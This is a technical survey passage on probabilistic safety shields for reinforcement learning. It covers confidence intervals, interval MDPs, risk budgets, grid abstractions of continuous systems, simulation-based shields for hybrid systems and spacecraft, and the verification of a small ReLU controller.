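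*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) uses the example of a die. If one face hasn't come up in five throws, Hoeffding's inequality with an error probability of 0.1 puts that face's probability between 0 and 0.55. Clopper-Pearson lowers the upper bound to 0.45. The relative difference grows with more data and smaller error probabilities. For an outcome that never occurred in 2,902 visits, with an error probability of one in a million, the upper bound is 0.05 with Hoeffding and 0.005 with Clopper-Pearson. This is especially useful for shields, since accidents are usually rare. For probabilities near 0.5 the gain is small, and Clopper-Pearson needs about 2,400 visits to match Hoeffding's precision with 2,902. By combining better intervals with knowledge of the model's structure, the paper's method needed up to a hundred times fewer samples.

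### Transitions that never occurred

If nobody knows which transitions exist, any action might lead straight to a bad state. With an upper end of 0.005, the adversary may assume that this happens with probability 0.005 at every step, which gives a 39% risk over 100 steps and certainty over unlimited time. More data lowers the 100-step risk, but the risk over unlimited time stays at 100% because the upper end never reaches zero.

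*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains why no statistical method can avoid this. Someone who tosses a coin forever will eventually see heads if heads is possible, and never otherwise, but no finite number of tails shows whether heads is possible.

Designers therefore add one of two assumptions. They may assume that they know the transition graph, which gives the possible successors of each action but not their probabilities, and set the probability of all other transitions to zero. Or they may assume a minimum probability p_min for every transition that exists. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses p_min to rule out unobserved successors. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed successors add up to more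 than 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for another successor. When an action has led to the same state every time and p_min is 0.01, ruling out another successor takes 1,444 visits at an error probability of one in a million.

If the designers don't know the graph, they must also divide the error among all conceivable transitions. One of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' test grids has 225 cells and five actions, and therefore 253,125 conceivable transitions, compared with at most 5,625 if the graph is known. Because Hoeffding's formula uses the logarithm of the error, this raises the number of visits per action by only about 30%.

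The larger danger is setting p_min too high. Suppose an action leads to a bad state with probability 0.001, but the designers have set p_min to 0.01. They have a 24% chance of never seeing that transition in 1,444 visits, in which case the test rules it out. The confidence level doesn't cover this error because it assumes that p_min is correct.

### The budget shield on an interval MDP

The simplest shield for a learned interval MDP replaces each action's risk with its worst-case risk. Galesloot and colleagues compute one from a fixed dataset that an earlier controller recorded, assuming that the graph is known. If the intervals are valid, every action that the shield allows also meets the limit on the real system, provided the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the ten worst of 1,000 shielded runs earned more on average than the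 typical unshielded run, at every dataset size. But the limit again applies to each action separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead adapt the risk budget, which bounds the whole run. Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of all next-state distributions that the intervals allow. The bound β on the smallest achievable risk must equal 1 in every bad state and satisfy, in every other state,

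minₐ max_{μ ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ μ(s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s)

This is the inductive inequality for a known model with an added maximum over μ, which stands for the adversary. For a rule with memory, s is a state of the product model. A shield exists if β at the start is at most the violation threshold p.

At run time, the controller declares its budgets α(s′) as it does for a known model, but the shield now checks them against the worst case. With a current budget of q, it accepts the choice if

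max_{μ ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ μ(s′) · α(s′) ≤ q

The action from the first section has successors with risk values 1, 0.2 and 0 and probability intervals [0.05, 0.2], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.6]. Its worst-case risk is 0.30, so a controller with a budget of 0.4 can take it and declare successor risks slightly above the minimum, for example 1, 0.325 and 0.125. The worst case is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.325 + 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.40, which equals the budget. If the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the average budget after this step is 0.30, so the controller has lost about a quarter of its permitted risk because the model is imprecise.

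The soundness theorem covers every controller that follows these rules. The proof for a known model still applies whatever distributions the adversary picks, so the probability of a violation is at most p and the controller always has an acceptable choice. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the adversary could have picked the real system's distributions, so the bound also holds for the real system, both during and after training. With ψ transitions and an error probability of τ for each interval, all the intervals contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

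### How much reward the shield can cost

The optimality theorem limits how much reward the shield can cost. For every policy that is safe against every adversary, the shield accepts some policy whose expected reward is almost as high. The loss is at most a fraction ε of the largest difference that the reward bounds allow, where

ε = d / (d + p − β(start))

and d is the largest gap between β and the exact worst-case risk under the most careful policy. If d = 0.001, p = 0.05 and β(start) = 0.03, then ε is about 0.048. An exact β makes it zero. The theorem requires bounded rewards and a β(start) strictly below p. It also requires that a sequence of abstract states and actions determines the underlying sequence of real states. This is trivially true when the shield uses the system's own states.

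Some policies that are safe on the real system are unsafe for other distributions in the intervals, and the shield may exclude them. A further theorem bounds this loss as well. For rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, it adds to ε the smallest value, over all numbers of steps T, of

γᵀ + (Tη + e) / (κ + Tη + e)

Here η is the largest distance (in total variation) between a learned distribution and the true one, and e is the error in the smallest achievable risk. The margin κ is how far below p the safest policy's risk stays in the worst case. The sum approaches zero as the data grow, but slowly. With γ = 0.95, κ = 0.02, η = 0.001 and e = 0, it is still 0.79, so the theorem would allow a loss of up to 79% of the largest possible difference. For realistic amounts of data, only experiments can show that the shield causes little loss.

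The implementation is also less flexible than the theorem. The network chooses the actions, but a fixed rule sets the budgets by adding the same margin to β for every next state. In Heck and colleagues' example with the states L and R, this always gives both states a budget of 0.5. The policy that is reckless in L and careful in R is safe, and the shield would accept it, but the implementation can never produce it.

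### What happens with point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on six tasks: two versions each of a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man maze. In one version of the grid, an agent that touches a bomb has to reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more, and the violation threshold is 1%. They sampled each action in each state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times and set the confidence level to 0.95. They then trained agents with PPO under four shields. One used the true probabilities, one treated the observed frequencies as exact, and two used intervals, one with a known graph and the other with a known p_min.

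Both interval shields kept the share of safe episodes above the required level in every task where they could be built. With few samples, they yielded less reward than the shield with the true model, but with many samples they yielded nearly as much. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that β(start) exceeded p, so no shield existed.

The shield built on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes, including in Pac-Man. This can happen because an action that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 has a 12% chance of never doing so in 20 samples, in which case the shield treats it as harmless. Among 50 such actions, about six will look harmless, and a controller trained to maximize reward will find the ones that earn high rewards. After 20 samples without a bad state,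 the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of reaching one is 0.52, at an error probability of one in a million.

The case for the interval shields depends mainly on the proof, because the experiments provide less evidence about whether the shields meet their thresholds. Each evaluation consisted of 15 episodes, and each setting had three training runs. A controller that violates the rule in 5% of episodes would still complete 15 episodes without a violation 46% of the time.

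### Learning the model during training

These experiments need a simulator that can sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers systems without one. The learner knows the graph, can only start from the initial state, and has to collect its data by acting. By default, the algorithm repeats three steps:

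1. It estimates an interval MDP from all transitions counted so far and computes a shield from it.
2. It trains the controller for 1,000 episodes. At each step, the controller takes the best action that the shield allows with probability 0.95. Otherwise it takes a random action and ignores the shield.
3. It adds the new transitions to the counts.

The adaptive shield allows any action whose worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 0.05. If no action qualifies, it allows the action with the lowest risk and any other whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest. This fallback matters most before the first update, when there are no data and nearly every action looks unsafe. The adaptive shield builds on Galesloot and colleagues' shield and, like that shield, ignores risk that the controller has already taken.

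Its default intervals are linearly updating intervals rather than Hoeffding or Clopper-Pearson intervals. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) used them to learn MDPs. The method starts with a wide interval and treats it as if it came from imaginary visits, here between 5 and 10. If the first interval is nearly [0, 1] and counts as 10 visits, k hits in N real visits give an interval from about k/(N + 10) to (k + 10)/(N + 10). New data that contradict the current interval can widen it again, which is useful when the environment changes.

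These intervals narrow quickly and let the shield relax its restrictions early, but they have no confidence level, so taking the worst case over them is only a cautious rule of thumb. Their width shrinks as 1/N, while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N. After 10,000 visits to an action with a true probability of 0.6, the interval is about 0.001 wide and contains the true value less than one time in ten.

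The experiments covered five environments with 202 to 2,000 states, and each of 21 configurations ran 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The final controllers broke the safety rule in 8.3% of episodes in an aircraft collision task, about 4% in three other environments, and 0.0% in the fifth, crossroads.

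In crossroads, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can end in an accident. In a second environment, gravity, the agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. The table shows how the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes depend on how far the shield looks ahead.

| Look-ahead | Crossroads: reward, unsafe | Gravity: reward, unsafe |
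|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57, 40.1% | 30.35, 99.2% |
| 25 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 22.16, 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% |
| 100 steps (default) | 5.12, 0.0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12, 0.0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield in crossroads has no effect on the final controller. A designer who doesn't already know how far away the danger is cannot tell from the shield that its look-ahead is too short. In gravity, a longer look-ahead steadily lowers reward and improves safety. The shield with the true probabilities reached a reward of 19.86 in gravity with 4.5% unsafe episodes, while the shield with the learned model reached less than half that reward at similar safety.

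### Caution against exploration

A cautious shield can prevent the learner from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. Suppose an action is harmless in practice, but the graph contains a transition from it to a bad state. With Clopper-Pearson intervals at an error of one in a million, the worst-case risk falls to 0.05 only after the learner has tried the action 283 times without an accident. With Hoeffding intervals, it takes 2,902 tries. The shield blocks the action until then, so the learner never gets to try it.

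The fallback helps only at first, while every action looks unsafe, by leaving the controller several to try. Once one route meets the limit, the shield permits that route and blocks less-explored alternatives. The algorithm therefore lets random steps bypass the shield. When the experimenters restricted random steps to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in gravity and in antlion, where an ant has to get past a predator.

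With a 5% chance of bypassing the shield at each step, more than 99% of 100-step training episodes contain at least one unshielded step. The method is therefore meant to keep violations rare during training, but it doesn't bound their probability.

Robust estimates didn't always make the final controller safer either. In the aircraft task, a controller trained with one of the less cautious estimators was unsafe in 5.2% of episodes, compared with 8.3% for the default. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the order in which the agent discovers routes. If the agent finds a mediocre route first and visits it often, the intervals for that route narrow and its worst case improves. A safer route with few visits still has wide intervals, so it looks worse. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best case in each interval, lets the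 agent try the safer route and learn how safe it is.

Point estimates can also be too cautious if they start from a strong prior. One estimator in the experiments begins with the equivalent of nine imaginary visits to every successor. For an action with two successors, one of them bad with probability 0.01, its initial risk estimate is 0.5, and it needs about 200 visits to get below 0.05. In antlion, the agent using this estimator almost never left the area around the start.

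In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) faced the same conflict without knowing the graph. They learned the graph and point estimates of the probabilities from recorded runs, and rebuilt the shield every 1,000 episodes. During training, their shield assumed that an untried action leaves the agent where it is, which gives no protection against a new danger. For the final shield, they proposed assuming that an untried action breaks the rule, which they acknowledge would have prevented exploration during training. In long zigzag grids with pits next to slippery tiles, shielded agents reached the goal sooner and fell into fewer pits. In grids where the pits lay farther from the best path, the shield made hardly any difference.

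### Intervals that change as data arrive

Adaptive shields have a statistical problem even when they use Hoeffding's intervals. The formula covers one interval computed from a number of visits fixed in advance. If the designers recompute the interval after every batch, each new interval could be wrong. If the total probability of error is 0.1 per update, the probability of at least one error in ten updates can be as high as 1, so there is no guarantee that all ten models are valid.

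Kueffner and colleagues consider a procedure that samples until its confidence interval is narrow enough. They show that when the decision to stop depends on the data, the procedure can, with probability one, return an interval that excludes the true value. This can happen because, given enough samples, a running average repeatedly strays outside any band around the true mean whose width shrinks like 1/√N. They conclude that the correctness proofs in most earlier work on verifying unknown MDPs by repeated sampling are invalid.

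A shield computed once from a planned number of samples, as in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments, doesn't have this problem. The problem would return if a designer found that no shield existed yet and kept sampling until one did.

One fix is to plan for infinitely many updates and give each successive one a smaller share of the allowed error probability, such as a half, a quarter, then an eighth. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. These take into account that successive estimates share most of their data. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. However, their method samples unsafe states freely, so it solves the statistical problem of an adaptive shield but not the problem of exploring safely.

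### Whether a grid is a safety abstraction

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state their theorems for models that may have infinitely many states, as long as a finite safety abstraction exists. This seems to cover a continuous system with a grid over it, but the definition is strict. An abstraction assigns every state s to one of finitely many abstract states. Apart from a technical condition on measurability, two states with the same abstract state must

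- have the same labels and the same available actions, and
- for every action, have identical sets of possible probability distributions over the next abstract state.

Their own examples satisfy this because they leave out only variables that don't affect safety, such as the coins in Pac-Man. Two states that differ only in coins have the same distribution over the next positions of the player and the ghost.

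A grid can satisfy the first condition if its lines follow the borders of the labelled regions, but it generally fails the second. For a system with fixed dynamics, each set contains a single distribution, so every point in a cell would need exactly the same probability of moving to each of the other cells. The system on a line from the first section violates this because it stays in its cell with probability 1 from the middle and 0.5 from either edge.

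The failure affects the estimate as well as the theorem. The Clopper-Pearson interval estimates one fixed probability, but the probability of staying in a cell depends on where in the cell the system starts. If every sample on the line starts from the middle of the cell, the system stays in the cell each time. After 1,444 visits, the interval for the probability of staying lies entirely above 0.99, although the true value at the edges is 0.5. More samples from the middle would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 0.5.

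The soundness theorem can still apply to a grid if each interval is wide enough to cover the transition probabilities from every point in the cell, such as [0.5, 1] for staying in the example. The designers can then assign every point in the cell the same set, which contains all distributions that fit these intervals. This makes the second condition hold by construction, and the real dynamics are one of the adversary's options. Kueffner and colleagues also note that widening the uncertainty sets can account for the error of an abstraction.

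The optimality theorem doesn't carry over in this way, because infinitely many sequences of real states can pass through the same sequence of cells. A shield built on a grid may therefore be safe but still exclude good policies, however much data the designers collect. To build the shield, the designers also need bounds on the transition probabilities from every point in a cell, including points from which they have no samples.

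## A continuous system cut into cells

A finite MDP gives each transition between cells a single probability, although the true value depends on where the system is within the cell. A shield computed from such a model can allow dangerous actions, even when the designers know the system's equations exactly.

### One cell, many risks

Take a system whose state is a single number x and which is unsafe from 1.0 on. The controller has two actions. *Hold* leaves x where it is, and *forward* changes it to

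x + 0.1 + v

where v is noise, uniformly distributed between −0.05 and 0.05. Because the controller can always hold afterwards, the risk of going forward is the probability that this one step ends at 1.0 or beyond.

The cell [0.8, 0.9) includes 0.8 but not 0.9. From any point in it up to 0.85, the step cannot cross into the unsafe region, so the risk is 0. Above 0.85, the risk is 10 · (x − 0.85). It is 0.2 at x = 0.87 and 0.4 at x = 0.89, and it approaches 0.5 toward the top of the cell.

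Suppose the designers want a single risk estimate for going *forward* from anywhere in the cell. They draw starting points uniformly from the cell, simulate one step from each, and compute the fraction that end in the unsafe region. The risk is zero in the lower half of the cell and averages 0.25 in the upper half, so the estimate is about 0.125. A shield with a limit of 0.2 then allows *forward* everywhere in the cell. But a controller that goes forward from 0.89 takes a risk of 0.4, which is twice the limit and more than three times the estimate. More samples would not fix this, because the estimate converges to the average risk over the cell.

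Training can produce this controller. A neural network usually receives the exact state, so it can behave differently at different points of one cell. If going forward earns the most reward near the top, the network will learn to wait there and then go forward. The 0.125 figure is correct only for a controller that goes forward equally often from every part of the cell.

### The loss of the Markov property

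In the example, the state x has the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The sequence of cells the system visits generally lacks this property, because earlier cells carry information about where the system is within its present cell.

Suppose the controller keeps going forward and the system is now in [0.8, 0.9). The table shows how the risk of the next step depends on the previous cell. The averages assume that the system was equally likely to be anywhere in that cell.

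| Previous cell | Possible positions now | Average risk of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| [0.6, 0.7) | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0 |
| [0.7, 0.8) | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.11 |
| [0.8, 0.9) | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.33 |

A system that has just jumped over a cell must have landed in the lower half of its new cell, where the next step is harmless. A system that moved forward without leaving its cell must be in the upper half. A finite MDP has to use the same probability in every case.

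Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators*, give an example in which a point moves around a circle by slightly more than a quarter turn at each step. The point can move from region A₂ to region A₁, but not if it has just arrived in A₂ from A₁. To capture this, they let each state of the abstraction represent the last few cells instead of one. For systems that have no control actions and settle into a unique long-run distribution, they bound the distance between the resulting distribution and the true one. Remembering one earlier cell would separate the three rows of the table above, but the 0.33 in the last row would still be an average over risks from 0 to almost 0.5.

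### Bounds that cover every point

An interval MDP avoids the problem if, as described earlier, each interval covers every point in the cell. For *forward* in [0.8, 0.9), the intervals are:

- [0, 0.5] for staying in the cell
- [0.5, 1] for moving to [0.9, 1.0)
- [0, 0.5] for reaching the unsafe region

Whatever happened earlier, the system is at some point in the cell, and its true probabilities lie within these intervals. If the history only makes some points more likely than others, the probabilities are averages over those points, so they still lie within the intervals. The adversary can choose different probabilities at every visit, so it can reproduce any effect of the history, and the guarantee holds even without the Markov property.

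Using the worst-case risk makes the shield more cautious than necessary. That risk is now 0.5, so a shield with a limit of 0.2 blocks *forward* in the whole cell, although the true risk is within the limit in 70% of it. Cutting the cell in half allows *forward* in the lower half. Cutting it into five equal parts allows *forward* in 60% of the original cell, and cutting it into ten allows it in the full 70%. But a grid ten times finer in every dimension has ten times as many cells for a system with one variable and a million times as many for a system with six.

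In *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes*, Jaeger, Bacci and colleagues (2020) prove that this kind of abstraction is sound. They give each cell the set of distributions over next cells that its points produce, then compute a lower and an upper bound on the smallest expected cost a controller can achieve. If the only cost is 1 for reaching a bad state, this is the smallest achievable probability of reaching one. The true value always lies between the bounds, and splitting cells never loosens them. For a limited number of steps and sufficiently continuous dynamics, the gap shrinks to zero as the cells get smaller. They conjecture that the same holds for unlimited time.

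They also compared the bounds with costs that a reinforcement learning tool had estimated from simulated runs on the same cells. Some estimates fell outside the bounds, as expected where the runs had produced little data. Computing the bounds requires a full model of the system, while the learning tool needs only runs. Estimating such bounds from data requires additional assumptions about the dynamics.

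Intervals are looser than these sets because the adversary can combine probabilities that no single point produces, as in the earlier example on a line. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) points out that standard intervals also ignore useful structure, such as noise that acts independently in each dimension. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proposes a more expressive class of abstractions to get tighter bounds.

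Designers can also keep single probabilities if they account for the error separately. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing MDP Abstractions Using Data with Formal Guarantees*, take the probabilities from one representative point per cell, usually its centre. In the example the centre is 0.85, where the risk is 0, so the finite MDP on its own would be even more misleading than the average. They therefore bound the probability that the real system and the finite MDP ever drift a distance ε or more apart within T steps:

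(S₀ + ψT) / (αε²)

The function S measures how far apart the two systems are, and S₀ is its value at the start. ψ limits the expected growth of S per step, and α relates S to the squared distance. The designers then check the finite MDP against a stricter rule, with the safe region shrunk by ε, and subtract the bound from the resulting probability of safety. Unless ψ is 0, the bound grows with every step, so the guarantee is weaker for longer missions.

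### A safety game on a grid

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) also avoids averaging, but does so by using no probabilities in the finite model. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden jumps. The paper's main example is a bouncing ball, described by its height and velocity, that loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds the controller decides whether to hit the ball, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. The ball counts as dead once it is almost on the ground and moving at no more than 1 metre per second. The shield has to prevent this, while the learner tries to hit the ball as few times as possible.

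The method divides the state space into equal boxes, called cells. An action leads from cell C to cell C′ if it can take some point of C to some point of C′. These transitions define a safety game, which the method solves as Alshiekh and colleagues do, counting any cell that contains an unsafe point as lost. The most permissive shield allows every action that is certain to keep the system in the winning region. In the one-dimensional example, it would block *forward* in [0.8, 0.9), because some points of that cell can reach the unsafe region.

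Finding the transitions is the difficult part. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can decide whether one cell can reach another. Even for the ball, where this is decidable, an exact answer may take doubly exponential time. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate one control period under each action from a grid of points in each cell, with n evenly spaced points along each dimension. For the ball, this gives 16 points per cell when n is 4. Every cell in which a simulation ends becomes a possible successor. They treat randomness as an extra dimension to sample, or use its worst value where they know it, such as the greatest loss of speed at a bounce.

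### What rests on proof and what on simulation

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield that is safe for the exact transitions between cells is also safe for the continuous system. The proof also covers a model with extra transitions, which only make the shield stricter. But simulation can miss transitions, and a missed transition can make a dangerous action look safe. The shields they compute from simulations therefore have no proof of safety.

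For comparison, they built a shield with JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. They tested the simulated shields with an agent that chose actions at random for a million episodes. The table shows some of the results for the ball.

| Method | Number of cells | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, n = 2 | 0.9 million | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
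| Simulation, n = 4 | 0.9 million | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| Simulation, n = 4 | 3.6 million | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 3.6 million | 24 h 30 min | start state considered unsafe |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 3.6 million | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

A million episodes without a violation put the random agent's risk below about five in a million per episode, at 99% confidence. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to stay safe by itself and would then rarely test the shield. But a network trained for reward could also learn to visit the cells where the simulations missed a transition, if those cells yield high reward. Unlike a proof, the tests cannot rule this out for every controller.

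A separate accuracy test used 100 million random states of the ball to check whether the model contained the transition that followed each one. With three points per dimension and cells with sides of at most 1, it did in more than 99% of cases. At exactly 99%, a 120-second run with 1,200 decisions would still include about a dozen transitions that the model lacks. Most of these must be harmless, probably because the missed cell is next to cells that the simulations reached and is just as safe.

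They also built shields for a random walk, a cruise control, an oil pump and a boost converter (a circuit that raises voltage). The last three needed between 1.1 million and 7 million cells on their finest grids, and up to five and a half hours of computation. Tests on these three found no violations.

One result for the converter shows that passing such a test reveals little about the model. On the coarsest grid, two points per dimension produced a shield that passed the test. With three or four points, the simulations found more transitions, and the algorithm classified the start state as unsafe. The first shield existed only because its model lacked those transitions. It may still be safe in practice, since a coarse grid can make a safe system look unsafe, but the safety game does not show that it is.

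The shields helped most when they were active during training. In the cruise control task, where a car has to follow another closely without crashing, an agent trained with the shield had a 39% lower cost than one shielded only after training.

### Better partitions

The ball has only two continuous variables, but its grid still needed hundreds of thousands of cells, partly because the edges of the cells rarely line up with the system's motion. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* with a point that circles an obstacle and never touches it. On a coarse square grid, the algorithm marks every cell unsafe, because each contains some point whose next step leads to a cell already marked. In polar coordinates, one axis of the grid is the distance from the centre, which never changes as the point moves, so the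 same algorithm marks only the cells that overlap the obstacle.

For the ball they replace height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free flight:

E = mgh + ½mv²

Here m is the mass, g the gravitational acceleration, h the height and v the velocity. A grid over energy and velocity needs 650 cells instead of 520,000, and computing the shield takes 1.3 seconds instead of 19 minutes. If the grid uses energy and height instead, every cell becomes unsafe, because a ball with a given energy and height could be either rising or falling. For a satellite that must avoid several obstacles, polar coordinates reduce the grid from 176,400 to 27,300 cells.

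In both cases the designers used physics to find the new coordinates. They knew of no suitable quantity for a pole balanced on a cart, so they computed a rough shield with a lookahead of only three steps and fitted a polynomial to its boundaries, which reduced the grid from 900 to 400 cells. The transformation preserves the soundness proof, but the implementation still finds transitions by simulation, so these shields have the same gap as the earlier ones.

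The group later built the method into the modelling tool Uppaal. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) adds an algorithm that merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions. The algorithm reduces a shield for the ball from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions without changing what the shield allows. The smaller shield is compact enough for an embedded device, though the tool still has to compute the full grid first.

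The new tool is easier to use, but it draws random outcomes instead of covering them evenly, because it could not reliably detect the sources of randomness in a Uppaal model. It therefore repeats each simulation m times. In the one-dimensional example with three points per cell, only simulations from the point just below 0.9 can show that going forward is dangerous, and each has about a 50% chance of doing so. With m = 1 the tool would miss the danger about half the time, and with m = 20 about once in a million. If each simulation had only a 1% chance of showing the danger, 20 repetitions would miss it 82% of the time.

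Users also make choices that affect safety. They can declare that leaving the grid is always safe, which makes the shield more permissive. They can leave variables out of the grid, and every simulation then starts with those variables at their initial values. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a poor choice of variables can make the shield unsound. They found no violation in 10,000 test runs for each of four models, which puts the risk per run below about 0.05% at 99% confidence.

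### Spacecraft shields from counted transitions

Some systems have too many variables for a grid over all of them. Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, study a satellite that photographs targets on Earth and may need thousands of variables to describe accurately. Every three minutes, a neural network chooses between charging the battery, slowing the reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn the spacecraft) and two imaging modes. For safety, the battery must never fall below 20% and the wheels must never exceed 80% of their maximum speed.

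The shield's model uses three quantities: how fast the spacecraft rotates, how fast its wheels spin and how much charge it has. It divides their values into 100 states. For each state and each of the four actions, Reed and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in Basilisk, a physics simulator for spacecraft, or four million in total. They started each run with values from that state and random values for everything else, such as orientation, then counted how many runs ended in each state.

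Reed and colleagues define a transition probability as the average over a distribution of starting points in the cell, like the 0.125 in the one-dimensional example. With 10,000 runs, a probability of 0.05 has a standard error of only about 0.002. The larger problem is that the starting points the network produces may not follow that distribution. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the three quantities alone are not Markov, since the next rotation rate also depends on how far the spacecraft is from its target orientation. They argue that randomising the orientation keeps the abstraction Markov. That is true of the finite model, but the spacecraft's orientation depends on what the network has just done, and is unlikely to be random after several minutes of imaging, for instance.

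They built three shields from this model, each with p = 0.05:

- The one-step shield allows an action if the probability of breaking the rule in the next step is below p.
- The two-step shield also treats a state as unsafe if it has no permitted action, and repeats this until no more states become unsafe.
- The Q-optimal shield allows an action if its risk is below p, assuming the most careful behaviour afterwards.

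A shield that tolerated no risk never found a safe action, so it would have been useless here. All three guarantees hold for the counted MDP, but they are limited even there. The one-step shield's guarantee covers only the next step. The two-step shield keeps the system in the safe set with a probability of at least 0.95 per step, which guarantees only about 0.95⁹⁰, or 1%, over an episode of 90 steps. The Q-optimal shield, like others with a limit per action, doesn't bound the risk of a whole run.

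The shields did much better than this in simulation. The network had to take five images, alternating between the two modes. Each row gives the results of 1,000 simulated deployments.

| Goal in training | Shield | Task completed | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | none | 92.7% | 55.3% |
| Task and safety | none | 90.9% | 11.7% |
| Task and safety | Q-optimal, added after training | 85.2% | 0.4% |
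| Task and safety | Q-optimal, during and after training | 73.4% | 0.2% |

The other two shields gave similar results, with violations in at most 1.2% of runs. Reed and colleagues take this as a sign that the counted probabilities are too pessimistic. The low threshold also helps, because if the average risk in a cell is below 0.05, at most 10% of the sampled starting points can have a risk of 0.5 or more. A network could still reach those points repeatedly, and the tests cover only the networks that Reed and colleagues trained.

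Training under the shield made the final controller worse, unlike in the cruise control task. The shield replaced more than half of the network's actions without any penalty, and the network came to rely on it. Brorholt and colleagues' agents could choose only from permitted actions during training, which may explain the difference.

Reed and colleagues state in their conclusion that the guarantees hold for the safety MDP, whose probabilities come from a simulator. They don't bound the error between this MDP and the simulator, or between this MDP and the spacecraft. Reed and Lahijanian later wrote that the guarantees hold for the empirical MDP but not necessarily for the true system, and they studied the spacecraft again using an interval MDP.

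## Checking one fixed neural network on a partition

A shield has to classify every action in every cell as safe or unsafe because it must work with any controller. If the network is trained and its weights are fixed, designers only need to check the action it takes at each point. They still need the system's equations and a division of its state space into cells.

Checking the network on its own is not enough. Many verification tools prove statements about a network's inputs and outputs, for example that a small change in the input never changes the action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a policy can be robust in this sense at every step and still violate safety, because errors build up over a long run. Designers therefore have to analyse the network together with the system it controls:

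1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. For each cell, bound the network's output over all points in the cell.
3. Use these bounds and the system's equations to find every cell the system could reach next.
4. Check whether the resulting finite model can reach a bad state, or how likely it is to do so.

### A cell in which the network takes two actions

Take the system from the previous section, whose position x is unsafe from 1.0 on. *Hold* leaves x unchanged, and *forward* increases it by between 0.05 and 0.15. Suppose a tiny network with two hidden neurons controls it:

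a = max(0, 1 − x)

b = max(0, 0.95 − x)

score = 2a − b − 0.23

Neurons that compute max(0, ·) are called rectified linear units (ReLUs). The network goes forward if the score is positive and holds otherwise. When x is below 0.95, the score simplifies to 0.82 − x, so this network goes forward below 0.82 and holds above it. Nobody can find such a rule by inspecting a network with hundreds of neurons, so a verifier computes bounds instead.

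The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer. In the cell [0.8, 0.9), a lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and b between 0.05 and 0.15. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.1 − 0.15 − 0.23 = −0.18 and at most 2 × 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.23 = 0.12. Its true range is only −0.08 to 0.02. The computed range is too wide because it combines the largest a with the smallest b, which never occur at the same point.

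Since the range includes both signs, the finite model must allow both actions everywhere in the cell. Going forward from the top of the cell can end in the unsafe region, so the check fails until the cell is split.

| Cell | Computed range of the score | Action | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.8, 0.9) | −0.18 to 0.12 | undecided | below 1.05 |
| [0.8, 0.85) | −0.08 to 0.07 | undecided | below 1.0 |
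| [0.85, 0.9) | −0.13 to 0.02 | undecided | below 1.05 |
| [0.85, 0.875) | −0.08 to −0.005 | hold | below 0.875 |
| [0.875, 0.9) | −0.105 to −0.03 | hold | below 0.9 |

The cell [0.8, 0.85) can stay undecided because both actions are safe there. In [0.9, 1.0), the computed score is always negative, so the network holds. A single step from below 0.8 never goes past 0.95. The system therefore never reaches the unsafe region from any start below 1.0.

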